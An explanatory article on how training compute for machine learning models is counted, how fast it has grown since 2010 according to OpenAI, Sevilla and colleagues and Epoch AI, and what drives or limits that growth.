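# Compute growth in machine learning since 2010 and how scaling laws divide a fixed compute budget

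## What is training compute, and how is it counted?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train a machine learning model. It has grown by about 4.4 times a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. A developer with a given number of chips and months can do only a limited amount of arithmetic, which is its compute budget, so it has to choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller model on more. Developers use scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, to help make that choice. Comparing budgets across models and years, or dividing one sensibly, requires a way to count the arithmetic.

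### Networks, tokens and loss

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. The input, converted to a list of numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums, and passes the results on. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. Like most language models since, it is a transformer, a type of network whose layers also contain a step called attention, in which the calculation for one word draws on the words before it.

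Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole, and rarer ones are split. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which averaged 3.94 characters each on a sample of English, up from 3.17 with the previous Llama vocabulary. The amount of text in a trillion tokens therefore depends on the vocabulary, and a trillion tokens from the newer one hold about a quarter more English than a trillion from the older one. D stands for the number of tokens a model processes in training, so text used twice counts twice.

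In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty in the right answer. The training software averages the loss over many tokens, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the average, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats the process on new text. Researchers then report the loss on text kept out of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set aside 660 million of their 23 billion tokens for this. Later stages, called post-training,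 tune the model to follow instructions or improve at particular skills such as coding.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total number of operations, and FLOP/s measures the number per second. The two are easy to confuse because many papers write "FLOPs" for the total, while many hardware sheets write "FLOPS" for the rate. Some papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in 24 hours at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) uses the petaFLOP, which is a total of 10^15 FLOP.

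Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, and some measuring software counts the pair as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, to match the way chip makers state peak speeds. Mixing the two conventions makes a total wrong by a factor of two.

### Where 6ND comes from

A layer that receives p numbers and outputs m has p × m parameters, because each output is a weighted sum of all p inputs. Processing one token uses each parameter once, to multiply an input and add the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. Running one token through all the layers of a network with N parameters, called the forward pass, therefore takes about 2N FLOP.

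The backward pass works out how to change the parameters. It starts at the loss and goes back through the layers, and at each layer it computes two sets of derivatives. One set gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each of the layer's parameters, which is what the update uses. The other gives the effect of a change in each of the layer's inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so without this second set the calculation could not continue backwards. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* writes both as matrix products. If X holds the inputs for a batch of T tokens, W the parameters, and Y = XW the outputs, then

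dL/dW = Xᵀ(dL/dY)  and  dL/dX = (dL/dY)Wᵀ.

Each product takes 2Tpm FLOP, the same as XW did. The backward pass therefore costs twice the forward pass, 4N per token, and over D tokens

**C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND.**

The two-to-one ratio is only approximate. Epoch AI points out that the ratio is one to one for a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to supply with derivatives. The ratio can rise to three to one when batches are very small, because the software then updates the parameters after every few examples. Neither exception matters much for large language models, which have dozens of layers and batches of millions of tokens.

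GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reach 3.14 × 10^23 by the same reasoning, with a slightly more exact parameter count. For Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 family, N is 405 billion and D is 15.6 trillion:

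6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is the figure Meta published. The later model took about 120 times as much compute. Only a factor of 2.3 of that came from size, and the other factor of 52 came from data.

### What the rule leaves out

The main computation that 6ND omits is attention, in which the network compares each token with the other tokens in its context, the stretch of text it handles at once. These comparisons multiply activations with each other and involve no parameters, so 6ND misses them, and the computation they require per token rises with the length of the context. For a transformer of standard proportions, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this missing computation to everything else as the context length divided by eight times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). Llama 3.1 405B has a width of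 16,384 and went through its main pretraining with a context of 8,192 tokens, so 6ND undercounts by about 6 percent. Meta then extended the context to 131,072 tokens in a further stage, where the ratio reaches one and 6ND counts only half of the arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues count slightly differently, with twelve in place of eight, and by their formula the omission in GPT-3 is under 2 percent.

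Embeddings cause the opposite error, making 6ND too high. An embedding is a table that gives each token in the vocabulary its starting list of numbers. The entries count as parameters, but looking one up takes no multiplication. The error is tiny in a big model but can be large in a small one. The table for Llama 3.1 405B has about 2 billion entries, half a percent of the model's parameters. For the original transformer of 2017, a layer-by-layer count in Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Using 6ND with all 210 million parameters gives 9.5 × 10^18, about a third too many, and most of the excess comes from 62 million embedding parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists test models in which leaving out the embeddings shrinks N by 8 percent at 900 million parameters and by 94 percent at 5 million. Researchers fit scaling laws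 to models in this range, so they have to state whether N includes embeddings.

The rule also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts is a sparse network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. Trinity Large, one of the models in the compute table in *ÜberWeb* (2026), has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would make the result about thirty times as large.

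### Counting from the hardware

Many developers do not disclose N or D. An outsider may still know something about the chips, and can then use a second method:

C ≈ number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × training time.

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. It falls well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because the work never divides perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 percent typical for large runs.

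Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example because both methods apply to it. Meta trained on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and reports about 400 trillion FLOP/s from each, at 41 percent utilization, which implies a peak of nearly 10^15. A survey, *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), in a later revision gives the total chip time as 30.84 million hours. So

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

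That is 17 percent above the 6ND figure. Chip time lost to breakdowns probably explains part of the gap (Meta lists 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone), and the hours may include work outside the main run.

The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the utilization figure already depends on the operation count. Engineers usually calculate utilization by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the model's FLOP per token, then dividing by the hardware's peak rate. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) does this for an earlier Llama model and gets 49 percent. The comparison above therefore mostly checks Meta's hours against its tokens and can't show whether 6 is the right multiplier.

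Chips can also do more arithmetic than 6ND. Storing every intermediate result of the forward pass for use in the backward pass takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them. Recomputing everything adds another forward pass, which raises the total to about 8ND without improving the model. Most published totals leave out this extra work.

When nobody reports utilization, the estimator has to guess it. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, Epoch AI starts from a reported 2,500 days of V100 chip time, takes a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, assumes 30 percent utilization, and gets 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50 percent utilization, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch therefore prefers to count operations where it can. Its database gives each entry a 90 percent interval, which extends a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models and a factor of 31 for the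 most speculative, including GPT-4.

Under European law, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or certain other media. The trade news site PPC Land reports that developers may estimate training compute by either method if the result is accurate to within 30 percent. It also reports that one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, falls just below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

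### Precision, and which stages count

Computers can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer. Shorter formats are less precise but much faster to compute with. In Epoch AI's averages for chips in use in 2021, the peak rate in a common 16-bit format was more than five times the 32-bit rate. The hardware method therefore depends on knowing which format the developer used. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report the format, Epoch estimates that the missing information could change the compute figure fourfold.

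The formula 6ND does not depend on numerical precision, so the operation count is the same in any format. Epoch counts a 16-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one. This keeps the bookkeeping simple, but developers can get more FLOP from the same chips by switching to a shorter format, so some of the recorded growth in compute comes from less precise operations.

A model's training compute also depends on which stages are counted. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP covers only pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators focus on the pretraining run, while granting that later stages can raise a model's capabilities considerably. Epoch records fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished base model, in a separate column. For years the choice made little difference because the later stages were small. It matters more with reinforcement learning, in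 which the model generates outputs, a procedure scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8N FLOP per generated token, with 2N to produce the token and 6N to train on it. Some methods also run each output through a fixed reference copy of the model, which adds another 2N.

Even a total that includes every training stage covers only the final model and leaves out failed runs and small experiments. Epoch AI notes that it can also miss the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or to train a larger "teacher" model for a smaller one to imitate. Two models with the same published figure may therefore have required very different amounts of compute to develop.

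### Power laws and growth rates

A power law has the form y = a·x^b. Multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a corresponding factor, whatever the value of x. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with ample data, the loss of their models fell in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large, if the law held that far.

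Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log a + b·log x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. On a chart where both axes are logarithmic, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, a power law is a straight line. This is how researchers usually spot one, and they extend the line to predict larger models.

Growth over time is a different kind of curve. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor g every year grows exponentially, and it makes a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Writers describe such growth by the yearly factor, by the doubling time, or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The conversions are

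orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g.

| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 0.15 | 24 months |
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months |
| 4.4× | 0.64 | 5.6 months |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives one trend both as 0.7 orders of magnitude per year and as a doubling time of 5.6 months. These figures differ slightly because of rounding. Taken literally, the first means growth of 5 times a year and the second 4.4 times. The difference is trivial over one year, but over ten years, growth of 5 times a year compounds to a factor of about 10 million, and growth of 4.4 times a year to about 2.7 million.

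## How fast has training compute grown since 2010?

Most estimates put the growth of training compute since 2010 at 4 to 5 times a year, or a doubling every five to six months. The best-known early estimate was more than twice as fast. To get these numbers, researchers generally list models with their publication dates and training compute, take the logarithm of the compute, and fit a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The result depends heavily on which models they include, because training compute can differ enormously between models from the same year. Among Epoch AI's entries for 2010, a vision network from the University of Montreal took 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP and a language model from Johns Hopkins University took 5.4 × 10^16, about 150 times as much.

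### OpenAI's estimate of 2018

The early estimate comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in 2018. They chose 15 fairly well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. The series starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The largest system, a Go-playing program from 2017 called AlphaGo Zero, used 300,000 times as much compute. Compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing by a factor of about 11.5 a year, which the analysis rounds to 10.

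Amodei and Hernandez counted operations where they could and otherwise estimated compute from chip time, usually assuming 33 percent utilization. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 470 and 500 petaFLOP. For a much larger project, an automated search for network designs, they gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, which is accurate enough for measuring growth over several years. An error of a factor of 3 at one end of a five-year series changes the yearly growth factor by about 25 percent, so compute would still have grown at least 9-fold a year.

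The choice of systems matters far more to the measured growth rate. The analysis also lists recent results that used modest amounts of compute, including the original transformer, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero came out in the same year and took about 18,000 times as much. A series that ended with the transformer would have shown much slower growth, although the transformer proved the more influential design. Amodei and Hernandez say they left the modest results out of the trend on purpose, because they wanted to know how much compute the most demanding projects used.

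The compute used to train the largest models did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace, it would have grown several hundredfold in the roughly two and a half years between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. He argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020. In 2022, Lohn and Musser still used the 3.4-month doubling time to extrapolate training costs, and concluded that the growth was unsustainable.

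### A longer series

Sevilla and colleagues tried to settle the disagreement by collecting more data, covering 123 milestone systems going back to 1952, and fitting separate trends to different periods. Across the 19 models from before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months (uncertainty range 17 to 29 months). This roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. OpenAI had found nearly the same pace in a 2019 addendum covering 1959 to 2012, although its older figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

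From 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled every 5.6 months across 98 models, with a range of 5.0 to 6.2 months. The growth rate changed with the arrival of deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, but the paper finds no visible jump that would date the change. Starting the series in 2012 instead of 2010 raises the doubling time only to 5.7 months.

The paper's third finding is less certain. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, a group of models from large companies used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others. When Sevilla and colleagues separated these 16 models, they found that training compute doubled every 9.9 months for the large models and every 5.7 months for the rest. This would explain the earlier disagreement. A series that begins with ordinary models and ends with AlphaGo Zero includes the jump between the two groups, so it looks very steep. A series from AlphaGo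 Zero to GPT-3 includes only the large models, whose compute grew more slowly, so it looks nearly flat.

However, the authors chose which models belonged to the large-scale group by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold. They say they are not confident in the distinction. A slightly different selection of 19 large models raises the upper end of the range from 17 months to almost 26. When they looked only at models that set a new record for compute, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015. There was a jump, since AlphaGo and its successors were far larger than their contemporaries, but the evidence for a lasting, slower trend among large models was thin.

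### Estimates since 2024

In May 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with a larger database. It found that training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year in each of four groups: all notable models, frontier models, the top language models, and the top models within leading companies. Epoch recommended that range as the baseline for forecasts, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

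The most recent figure for large language models is at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth at 5 times a year since 2020, based on the top five models, for a total increase of about 10,000 times. The 90 percent interval is 4 to 6 times a year, which compounds over six years to a total increase of between about 4,000 and about 47,000 times.

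Using Epoch's database, Our World in Data reported on December 2, 2026 that training compute for the wider group of notable models had grown by a factor of roughly 4.3 each year since 2010.

| Source | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 selected systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone models | 1952–2010 | 21 months | 1.5× |
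| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Notable and frontier models | To 2024 | 5.2–6.0 months | 4–5× |
| Epoch AI | Top five language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |
| Our World in Data | Notable models | 2010–2026 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |

Because the later estimates share data, their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. Epoch AI's database began as the dataset for the paper by Sevilla and colleagues and has since grown. A systematic error in how Epoch estimates compute or chooses models would therefore affect all the later estimates.

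### From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest training compute estimate in the database. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or two billion times AlexNet's total.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since the row above | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | – | Operation count from the published design |
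| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | About 6× | Published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | About 4.5× | Epoch estimate from secondhand reports |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About 9.4 × 10^26 | About 3× | Estimate in Epoch's database |

Growth from the first row to the last averages roughly 4.6 times a year, close to the fitted trends. Because the average covers 14 years, an error in a single figure has little effect on it. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra were wrong by a factor of 31, the widest margin Epoch uses, the average would still lie between 3.6 and 5.9.

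The growth rates from one row of the table to the next are much less reliable. The apparent slowdown, from 6 times a year to 3, depends on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, which is based on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the length of the training run. That figure could be off by a factor of 31 either way, so growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra could be anything from 1.1 to 8 times a year. GPT-3 is also an awkward starting point because it was unusually large for a language model of 2020. Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra is about 3.6 times a year, while Epoch's fitted line, which starts lower because it includes GPT-3's smaller rivals, rises 5 times a year.

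The record for the largest training run also hints at a slowdown. Before GPT-6 Astra, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra less than doubled that record about 14 months later, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have raised it more than sixfold. But one slow year is weak evidence about the underlying trend, because the record has always risen in jumps. It barely rose between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, and then GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

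The GPT-6 Astra figure is hard to check from outside. OpenAI describes the model as its largest training project, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the same report, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, says that pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip on which most developers train models) at a data center in Texas. At the speed Meta got from each of its H100 chips, 100,000 of them would need about nine months to perform 9.4 × 10^26 operations. Chips two and a half times as fast would need less than four months. Both are plausible lengths for a project of this size, so the estimate is reasonable, but a total half or twice as large would be equally consistent with the number of chips.

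### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from how the group is defined, because "notable" is a loose category. Under the documentation in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model counts as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results, historical significance, or a high training cost, and staff can add others at their discretion. Epoch AI's main data page gives the citation threshold as 1,000. To qualify on cost, a model must have cost more than a million dollars to train and at least 1 percent as much as the most expensive model so far.

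That last criterion makes selection depend partly on the quantity being studied. A model can qualify because it was expensive to train, while a cheaper one needs enough users, citations or strong results. Where a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch also prefers the one that used the most compute. These rules are sensible for a database of important models, but the resulting trend describes the upper part of the field. Compute for the typical research project has probably grown more slowly.

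"Frontier" is a stricter category, which Epoch AI applies to models that were in the top ten by training compute when they came out. The exact cutoff seems to matter little, since Epoch found no statistically significant differences in growth when it repeated one analysis with the top 5, 10 and 15 models. Varying the first year between 2017 and 2019 also gave very similar results. Epoch currently uses "large-scale" for any model above 10^23 FLOP. Because this threshold is fixed, a growing number of fairly ordinary models cross it each year.

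Growth rates estimated over short periods are less reliable than those estimated over long ones. For the 79 models from 2016 to 2022 in Sevilla and colleagues' dataset, the date explains only a third of the variation in the logarithm of compute, and the doubling time could be anywhere from 4.9 to 10 months. For 2010 to 2022, the date explains 70 percent of the variation. A slowdown or acceleration lasting two or three years would be hard to detect in data this scattered.

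The database's coverage is also uneven. In June 2026 it held 215 models from before 2010 and more than 3,300 from later years. Epoch drew the older models mostly from textbooks and reviews, so the slow growth before deep learning is a trend among models that are still remembered. Epoch adds prominent new models within days or weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months, so the latest part of the chart over-represents well-known and probably larger models.

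### Missing and indirect figures

The most serious gap in the data comes from developers keeping their compute figures secret. About half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models, according to Our World in Data. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. A trend fitted to the models with figures is accurate only if the missing ones are similar, and nobody outside the companies can check that. The true trend is steeper than the fitted one if developers hide mainly their largest runs, and flatter if the missing models are smaller than their reputation suggests.

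When developers disclose neither a model's size nor the hardware they used, Epoch AI can still estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that would normally produce the model's score, and combines the results from many benchmarks.

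This method's weakness is its assumption that the model was trained about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. If a developer uses better methods or data to reach a score with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that normally takes 2 × 10^26, the method will give an estimate near the higher figure. Epoch reduces the problem by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But outsiders can't know how efficient a secretive developer has become, and the error grows if the best developers become more efficient than those that publish.

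Counting only pretraining compute can cause the opposite error, making measured growth too slow. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of total training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. The other stages have since grown, so a pretraining-only total can miss much more of a 2026 model's compute than of GPT-3's.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the secretive developers, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). His co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He added that some of the models below 10^26 FLOP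 had advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that some models used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

The ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is low relative to the trend. It is about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and less than three times the compute Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

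The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training compute, points out that the statement is compatible with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the smaller Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations, which about 50,000 H100 chips could supply. He now guesses that it used 16-bit training and the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. That is a quarter as many operations on half the hardware, because an H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. Part of his overestimate therefore came from a wrong guess about the number format.

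The disclosure does not refute the growth trend for the largest known runs. Claude models are absent from the top of the database, and the estimates for AlexNet, GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B are based on published details that Anthropic's statement does not affect. Anthropic may also be unusual, since McCandlish believes his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he has no access to their data. If he is right, outside estimates could be too high for Claude but still roughly correct for GPT-6 Astra or Grok 4.

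Outsiders estimate the training compute of secretive developers' models from the same kinds of evidence, so a mistake in one estimate may also affect others, which weakens confidence in the most recent part of the trend. Overstating every figure by the same factor would not change the measured growth rate, but an error that grew with secrecy would. If estimates were accurate in 2020 and three times too high by 2026, measured growth of 5 times a year would correspond to true growth of about 4.2. If they were ten times too high by 2026, the true rate would be about 3.4, below Epoch's 90 percent interval.

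Growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year is well supported up to about 2023, when developers still published enough detail to estimate the compute used for many of the larger models. Since then, it has been a reasonable estimate for the largest runs, but with more uncertainty than the published interval includes. It is a poor guide to the compute used for any particular leading model, because a developer can now match the most capable models with much less compute than the largest runs use.

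## What has driven the growth, and what could slow it?

Training compute has grown mainly because developers have spent more on it. They have trained on more chips and run them for longer, and each new generation of chips has done more work per dollar. Longer runs may stop adding to the growth as early as 2027, and the leading developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips forever. After that, growth will depend on how quickly chip makers expand production and how much investors will pay for it.

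### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Apart from changes in utilization, growth in training compute is the product of growth in the number of chips, chip speed and training time. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the three for frontier models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | About 40% |
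| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | About 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | About 27% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the growth rates, because the factors multiply. The three medians multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because different models lack data for different factors. Using only models with data for all three, Epoch got 4.3. Utilization may also have helped a little. It grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with estimates, which are too few for a firm conclusion. Among the top five models at each date, rather than the top ten, the number of chips accounted for nearly half of the growth.

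### What the growth costs

The same growth can be divided into the money developers spend and the computing power each dollar buys. In November 2026, Epoch AI put growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year. Together these give

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2 times a year,

which nearly matches the measured fivefold growth in compute for frontier language models. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending.

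The match is partly coincidence, because the series cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the performance trend in 2023, while Epoch's dashboard gives no period for training costs. The performance figure also averages over all AI chips sold, including those bought to run models or recommend videos.

Older estimates of growth in spending and performance per dollar account less well for the growth in compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated the cost of 45 final training runs from electricity use and hardware depreciation. Costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, a rate that would take the largest runs past a billion dollars by 2027. An earlier Epoch estimate had performance per dollar growing 1.35 times a year. Together, the two rates imply that compute grew about 3.2 times a year, but it was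 growing 4 to 5 times a year. Higher utilization and shorter number formats could explain some of the difference.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including experiments and staff. Hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost, researchers and engineers 29 to 49 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. Developers can therefore afford expensive electricity, but they still need a large enough supply.

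Chip performance per dollar has improved in bursts. According to Epoch AI, it rose only 6 percent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. The average of 49 percent a year has a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent and depends heavily on that one change of generation. Prices of individual chips have risen, but much more slowly than their performance. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is about 200 times as powerful.

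### Why very long runs stop paying

Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. One economic reason to expect this growth to stop is that chips and training methods keep improving. A developer that starts a very long run commits itself to methods, and usually chips, that will be out of date well before the run ends.

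Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the limit lies. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget wants to finish a model by a certain date and has to decide when to start. A later start gives it better chips and methods but leaves less time to use them. If the run would last L years, delaying the start by a short time d loses a fraction d/L of the running time. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the same delay makes the remaining time more productive by a fraction g × d. Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss, that is, as long as L is greater than 1/g. The best length is therefore

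L = 1/g.

Epoch's more recent estimates are that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that chip performance per dollar rises 1.35 times a year. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of each, so

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

L = 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Two developers with equal budgets might plan to finish on the same day, with one starting two years before that day and the other 8.6 months before it. In this model, the later starter finishes with more than twice as much effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.

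Developers could exceed the limit by a few months and lose little effective compute, though. By the same formula, a 12-month run gets only 6 percent less than an 8.6-month run, while an 18-month run gets 30 percent less.

The limit is also uncertain, mostly because nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the longest sensible training run. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, but the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

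A rising budget gives a developer another reason to delay a run if it can't add chips partway through. If it can add them, it can start now and spend the new money as it arrives. Sevilla and colleagues first found that adding chips during the run completely cancels the effect of rising budgets, but that result considers only improvements in chips. In May 2026 they added a case in which methods improve too. Because most of the chips arrive late in the run, starting early adds little compute and commits all of it to older methods. With the growth rates from 2022, the best length in this case is 10.2 months, compared with 1.2 years for a fixed budget. With the newer rates and spending that grows 3.5 times a year, the same formula gives between six and seven months. A developer that could adopt new methods partway through would have less reason to wait.

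If training runs stopped getting longer while everything else continued, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster or spreading a run across several data centers, but both need more chips.

### Chip supply and the labs' share of it

Epoch AI reports that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. It also reports that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5 times a year.

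The total stock can grow faster than the additions for a while. Suppose chip makers add two units in a year to a stock of one, bringing it to three. If additions then grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, chip makers add five units the next year and the stock reaches eight, 2.7 times its previous size. A year later it reaches 20.5, which is 2.6 times eight. The stock's growth rate gradually approaches that of the additions, so the 2.5 figure is the better guide to the next few years.

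Part of the gap between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from the choice of dates. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch also fitted the 3.3 figure to quarterly sales, over a period that includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, estimating that in 2025 the stock tripled while additions grew 2.7 times.

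Sales may have slowed further since then, but the change is not statistically significant, and Epoch's data did not yet include Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Google's TPU chips show no sign of a slowdown. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

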